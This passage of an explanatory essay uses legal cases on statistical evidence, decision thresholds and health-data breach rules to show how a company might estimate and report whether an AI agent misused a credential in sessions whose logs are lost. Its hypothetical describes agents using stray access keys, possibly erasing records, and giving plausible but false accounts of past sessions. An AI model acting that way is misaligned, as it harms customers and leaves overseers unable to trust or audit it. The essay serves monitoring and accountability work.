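With an estimate of 3.0 per cent, the officer can't announce that an agent misused a credential. It isn't clear that she could at 60 per cent, or even at 99. Courts have long had to decide when a probability is high enough for a finding of fact, and they sometimes refuse to make a finding that is very probably true.

### Probable guilt without a verdict

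In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Nobody issued tickets, and no witness can identify who paid. The organisers sue one spectator. Civil courts normally require only that a claim be more probable than not, and the probability that this spectator did not pay is 50.1 per cent. Most people still think the organisers should lose. *Statistical evidence and the problem of specification* calls Cohen's gatecrasher case the classic version of a problem that philosophers and lawyers have debated for more than forty years.

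The difficulty remains even when the probability is higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes another case, in which 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard and the other takes no part. Each prisoner is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, but it seems wrong to convict any of them on this evidence alone.

Suppose a login server keeps only totals, which show that agents used stray access keys in 501 of 1,000 sessions whose logs are gone. The company can state as a fact that 501 sessions involved misuse, but not that the particular session a customer asks about was one of them, even though it is more likely than not.

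Thomson (1986) discusses an accident that, on the known facts, was 60 per cent likely to have been caused by a cab from the Red Cab company. She argues that this isn't enough because good evidence must be causally connected with what happened. A witness says the cab was red because it was red, whereas Red Cab's share of the town's cabs would be the same whichever cab caused the accident. According to MIT OpenCourseWare notes on her article, Thomson thinks such a connection provides a kind of guarantee that a correct verdict isn't just luck. But the guarantee can be weak, because a court that believes a witness who is wrong 30 per cent of the time also needs some luck to reach a correct verdict.

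Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare statistics on the Blue Bus Company's share of a town's buses with a witness who is about 70 per cent reliable and recognises a bus as the company's. They explain the difference between the two kinds of evidence by sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus's share of the town's buses would have been the same. The legal scholar Michael Pardo objects that what matters in law is safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been wrong. It is also unclear why a court should give up accuracy for sensitivity. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend their account against Pardo, but they too doubt that theories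 of knowledge should determine legal policy.

The philosopher Martin Smith judges whether evidence justifies a belief by asking whether its falsehood would need explaining. If the witness named Blue Bus and the bus was someone else's, something must explain the error, such as poor light or a lie. If the spectator at the rodeo turns out to have paid, there is nothing to explain, because 499 people did. Ross, who lists the rival explanations, calls this a theory of "normic justification". But the theory can rank weak evidence above very strong evidence. When police find a suspect only by searching a DNA database, a false match may need no explanation beyond coincidence, even if the odds against it are a hundred million to one. Smith treats such matches like other bare statistics, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some US appeal courts have accepted them as sufficient for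 a conviction.

Others think that probability is enough and that our reluctance to use statistics is a bias. Eyewitnesses are often unreliable, so a court that prefers them to better statistics will make more mistakes. The usual reply is that the rodeo organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, although everyone knows that 499 of them paid. This reply is weaker than it looks, because 1,000 verdicts based on witnesses who are 70 per cent reliable would include about 300 mistakes, and people still accept each of those verdicts.

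These explanations concern what the officer may do with her probability, especially if she wants to blame someone. They don't give her a reason to change it. On the question of what she may do, Thomson, Smith, and Enoch and colleagues would all want her to look for evidence that the misuse itself left behind.

### The smuggler's seven earlier trips

The closest legal precedent for a lost log is a drug case. On 10 December 1991, customs officers at Kennedy Airport in New York stopped Charles Shonubi, who had flown from Nigeria. He passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. His passport and his attendance records at work indicated seven earlier trips since September 1990, but nobody had a record of what he carried on them.

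Under the sentencing rules of the time, Shonubi's sentence depended on the total weight of heroin he had smuggled, including on trips he had not been charged for. Judge Jack Weinstein found that Shonubi had smuggled heroin on all eight trips, multiplied 427.4 grams by eight, and sentenced him to 151 months in prison for 3,419.2 grams.

On appeal, the court in *United States v. Shonubi* (Cardamone, 1993) agreed that all eight trips were for smuggling. Shonubi had used two passports, avoided direct flights and earned $12,000 a year, which could not have paid for eight tickets at $900 or more each. But the court rejected the multiplication as speculation and required "specific evidence" of the quantity, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony.

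For his second *United States v. Shonubi* opinion, Weinstein (1995) consulted statisticians. The government's expert, David Boyum, used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport in the same period with heroin in their stomachs. He had a computer draw seven of their loads at random, add them up and repeat this 100,000 times. He concluded from the results that Shonubi was 99 per cent likely to have brought in more than 2,090.2 grams on his seven earlier trips.

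The defence replied that data on other people could prove nothing about Shonubi. It also argued that smugglers probably carry more as they gain experience, and that officers are more likely to catch those with large loads, so both the eighth trip and the 117 arrests would overstate the earlier amounts. A court-appointed panel of experts agreed that the data alone were not enough, but thought that the data and the other evidence together supported a total of at least 1,000 grams. One panel member had filled 103 balloons with a pound of powdered sugar and thought about what swallowing them would involve. He assumed that Shonubi had learned to carry more over time, and made two estimates of the total for all eight trips, 1,479 and 1,930 grams.

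Weinstein also made his own estimate, which shows how the standard of proof can change the answer. He put the probability that Shonubi carried heroin at 99 per cent for the last trip and 95 per cent for the one before, falling by five percentage points for each earlier trip. Counting only trips with a probability of at least 95 per cent gave 752 grams. Lowering the threshold to 70 per cent gave 1,964 grams, and lowering it to 50 per cent gave 2,110. He concluded that the total was between 1,000 and 3,000 grams and again sentenced Shonubi to 151 months, this time including an increase for perjury.

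The appeal court rejected this too. Newman (1997), in the second *United States v. Shonubi* appeal, wrote: "We required specific evidence of what Shonubi had done." The data showed what 117 other people had done. Weinstein had pointed out that the 427.4 grams was itself an estimate, since a chemist had tested only four of the 103 balloons. Newman answered that those four balloons were at least Shonubi's. He also cited the defence's statistician, Michael Finkelstein, who had pointed out that the chemist picked the four balloons at random, whereas nothing random determined which trip, or which smugglers, the officers caught. Logs that survive a disk failure can similarly be treated as a random sample, but logs that survive for unknown reasons, like the arrests, cannot.

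The appeal court ordered a sentence based on 427.4 grams, and Shonubi received 97 months. In the last *United States v. Shonubi* opinion, Weinstein (1997) called the outcome just but the reasoning dubious. The Federal Rules of Evidence generally admit anything that makes a relevant fact more or less probable, and contain no category of "specific" evidence. Weinstein thought the appeal court had invented the category to soften sentencing rules that many judges considered cruel.

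Newman's reasons partly support this reading. He accepted that the data arguably gave some basis for an estimate, and he defended the stricter requirement by pointing out that the rules punished uncharged conduct as severely as a conviction. *Shonubi* is therefore a good precedent for requiring more than statistics before punishing someone, but it gives little reason to ignore statistics when deciding what probably happened.

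### Specific evidence about a lost session

By Newman's standard, the rate of misuse in tests or at other companies would not be specific evidence about a lost session. Nor would the same agent's behaviour in its logged sessions, just as what Shonubi carried on his eighth trip did not establish what he carried on the others. Rerunning the model on the lost session's prompt comes closer, but a result such as misuse in two of ten reruns would be the same whether or not the original session ended in misuse.

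Specific evidence would be a trace of what the agent did in that session. An outside service might have recorded a login with a stray key, or the key might still be in a saved copy of the agent's working memory. The closest thing to an admission would be a message the agent wrote at the time. Asking the agent months later would be much less useful, because an agent normally keeps no memory of a finished session and may give a plausible answer whether or not it misbehaved.

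Evidence specific to one session can still be weak. In the earlier example, learning that an employee had deleted a session's log by hand raised the probability of misuse only to 4.8 per cent. A stray login reported by the outside service would be stronger evidence. Suppose the prior is again 0.001, and the service would report such a login in half of all sessions with misuse and, by mistake, in one clean session in 10,000. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 5,000 and raises the probability to 83 per cent. A second, independent trace with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise it to 99.8 per cent, and the officer could then reasonably say that the agent misused a credential.

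A sensible standard for saying that misuse occurred in a particular session would require both a high probability and at least one trace of that session. Saying that misuse occurred at some point during the whole period doesn't require traces of individual sessions, because the login server's totals could establish this without identifying any session.

Demanding specific evidence from everyone could reward a company for losing its logs. The legal scholar Dale Nance argues that courts should not hold a defendant liable when evidence one would reasonably expect to see is missing. That rule would protect a company even when it was the one that failed to keep the logs.

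### Acting on 3 per cent

The officer can act without deciding whether the event happened. Let $p$ be its probability, $H$ the harm that acting now would avoid if it did happen, and $C$ the cost of acting. She should act if

$$pH>C,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p>\frac{C}{H}.$$

Suppose that replacing every credential the agents could have reached costs 20,000 dollars, and would prevent a million dollars of further harm if an agent had misused one. Replacing them is justified if the probability of misuse is above 2 per cent, so at 3.0 per cent she should replace them. If switching off the agent would cost 400,000 dollars and prevent the same harm, the threshold would be 40 per cent and she should leave it running. The calculation should include only harm that can still be prevented. For example, new credentials won't bring back customers' data that an agent has already sent to a stranger.

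Disagreements about the probability affect the decision only when the estimates fall on both sides of the 2 per cent threshold. The exponential prior gave 2.5 per cent, the worst prior that fitted the officer's beliefs gave 4.0 and the flat prior gave 28. All three are above the threshold, so people who hold these priors should agree about replacing the credentials. But when the officer left open how likely the event's log was to survive, her range was 1.1 to 10 per cent, which includes the threshold. She would then have good reason to find out why the logs disappeared.

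The same method can show how much more evidence is worth. Suppose the officer could restore the 20,000 lost logs from a backup and search them before deciding. The search would have a 1.9 per cent chance of finding misuse, in which case she would replace the credentials. Otherwise her estimate would fall to 1.1 per cent, below the threshold, and she would keep them. Her expected loss, counting both the cost of new credentials and any harm she fails to prevent, would fall from 20,000 to about 11,200 dollars. The search is therefore worth up to 8,800 dollars, if the delay does no harm.

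Some theorists derive standards of proof in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the rule that a court should convict if the odds of guilt exceed the harm of convicting an innocent person divided by the harm of acquitting a guilty one. If the first mistake is nine times as bad, the court needs a probability above 90 per cent. If the two are equally bad, as they might be in a civil case, it needs more than 50 per cent. The gatecrasher loses under this rule, so people who think he should win must either find some further harm in the verdict against him or accept that a finding of fact is more than a decision under uncertainty.

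### A rule that presumes a breach

Legislators and regulators can also decide in advance what a company must do when nobody knows what happened. US hospitals and health insurers, for example, must tell patients about breaches of their data. Under *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (Code of Federal Regulations, section 164.402, 2009), any use or disclosure of patient data that the privacy rules don't permit counts as a breach unless the organisation demonstrates "a low probability" that someone compromised the data. The regulation gives no figure for "low", but it requires a risk assessment that covers at least what the data were, who received them, whether anyone acquired or viewed them, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

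Before 2013, an incident counted as a breach only if it posed a significant risk of harm to the patients. According to Inside Privacy's *HITECH Update 3 HHS Revises Breach Notification Rule*, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted the presumption because it believed that many organisations had set a higher threshold for notification than it intended.

The change matters most when evidence is missing. In *When do covered entities need to report ransomware incidents to HHS* (2016), a reporter asked the department whether a hospital had to report an attack that locked its data if there was no evidence that the attackers had copied anything. A spokeswoman cited the presumption. HHS's *Fact Sheet* on ransomware explains that attackers who encrypt patient data have taken control of it, which the rules forbid as a disclosure. The hospital must then notify patients unless it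 can show that compromise was improbable, for example by identifying the malware and examining its communications. It must also keep the documents that support its conclusion.

A similar rule for AI agents would give companies a reason to keep logs. Suppose it required the officer's company to warn its customers unless she could show that the probability of misuse was below 5 per cent. Starting from 10 per cent, she would need a detection probability of at least 0.53, which at a recall of 0.9 means keeping and searching at least 59 per cent of the logs. Her company would pass with an estimate of 3.0 per cent, while a company with no logs would stay at 10 per cent and have to send the warning. If companies had to warn customers only when they found misuse, a company with no logs would never have to send one.

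If 1,000 companies kept no logs, the presumption would make all of them send warnings, even if the event had happened at only 100. The health rule limits such false alarms by applying only after someone has established that an improper use or disclosure took place. But this weakens the incentive to keep good records, because an organisation with poor ones may never discover the disclosure that would trigger the presumption. The regulation partly closes this loophole by treating a breach as discovered on the day that "reasonable diligence" would have revealed it. A hospital has at most 60 days from that day to notify its patients, even if it never looked for the breach.

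### Checking estimates when the answer never arrives

If the lost logs never turn up, nobody can tell whether the officer's 3.0 per cent was a good estimate. She can still test the method behind it by extending the synthetic tests that developers run on monitors to include lost logs. A colleague could plant one stray login in each of 100 sets of past logs, mix these with clean sets, delete a random fifth of the logs in every set and give her the rest. If her detection probability is 0.72, she should find about 72 of the planted logins. If she finds only 40, she has overestimated that probability, and her estimate should have been 6.3 per cent.

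Planting logins tests the detection probability but not the prior, because the officer's colleague chose how many to plant. Recovered logs are better for testing the whole estimate. The officer's figures imply a 1.9 per cent chance that searching a restored backup would find misuse, and she could write down that prediction before anyone opens the files. The discovery of Anthropic's fourth break-in, in transcripts that the July search had skipped, similarly tested the estimates of anyone who had trusted that search. But investigators often recover logs because they suspect something, so recovered logs may contain more misbehaviour than those that stay lost.

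The Brier score isn't ideal for rare events because it barely separates a low estimate from a far more overconfident one. Lower scores are better, and if misuse turns out to have happened, an estimate of 3 per cent scores 0.94 and an estimate of 0.01 per cent scores 1.00. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, is also better when lower, and it separates the two estimates more clearly, at 3.5 and 9.2.

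Scoring low estimates also takes many cases. Suppose one analyst's estimates of 3 per cent are accurate, but when another analyst says 3 per cent, the event happened in 6 per cent of cases. Telling the two apart, with about a one in twenty chance of error in each direction, takes roughly 500 independent cases with known answers. Few companies will have that many real cases, so most of this checking will have to use planted events.

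Unresolved cases should not count as cases where nothing happened. If only half of all misuse came to light, accurate estimates of 3 per cent would look twice as high as they should be. Analysts would then get better scores by understating the risk.

### "No evidence of", "cannot rule out" and "unlikely"

Most readers see only a sentence about the event, not the calculation. "We found no evidence of misuse" gives the result of a search but not how likely the search was to detect misuse. The officer could truthfully write it with an estimate of 3.0 per cent that misuse happened. Someone with a prior of 50 per cent could write it after the same search, with an estimate of 22 per cent, and a company that had no logs to search could write it too. Readers need to know the detection probability to learn anything from the sentence.

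"We cannot rule out misuse" is true whenever the probability is above zero. Even a perfect monitor wouldn't change that for the officer, because 20,000 logs would still be missing. The phrase is more useful when the writer specifies where evidence may be missing. For instance, Wijk and colleagues said they couldn't rule out that agents had erased records after 13 July, so readers know which days need further work.

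Of the three phrases, only "misuse is unlikely" expresses a probability, but it could mean 3 per cent or 30 per cent. If the thresholds are 2 per cent for replacing credentials and 40 per cent for switching off the agent, either figure justifies replacing the credentials and leaving the agent on. If switching off the agent cost 200,000 dollars instead, its threshold would be 20 per cent, and the reader would need to know which figure the writer meant.

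The officer could avoid these problems by writing: "We searched the logs of 80,000 of our 100,000 sessions and found no misuse. If there was one misuse, the search had about a 72 per cent chance of finding it, assuming that the other 20,000 logs were lost at random. We thought the chance of misuse was 10 per cent before the search and now put it at 3 per cent." A customer who disagrees with the 10 per cent, or who doubts that the logs were lost at random, can use the same statement to work out a different answer.
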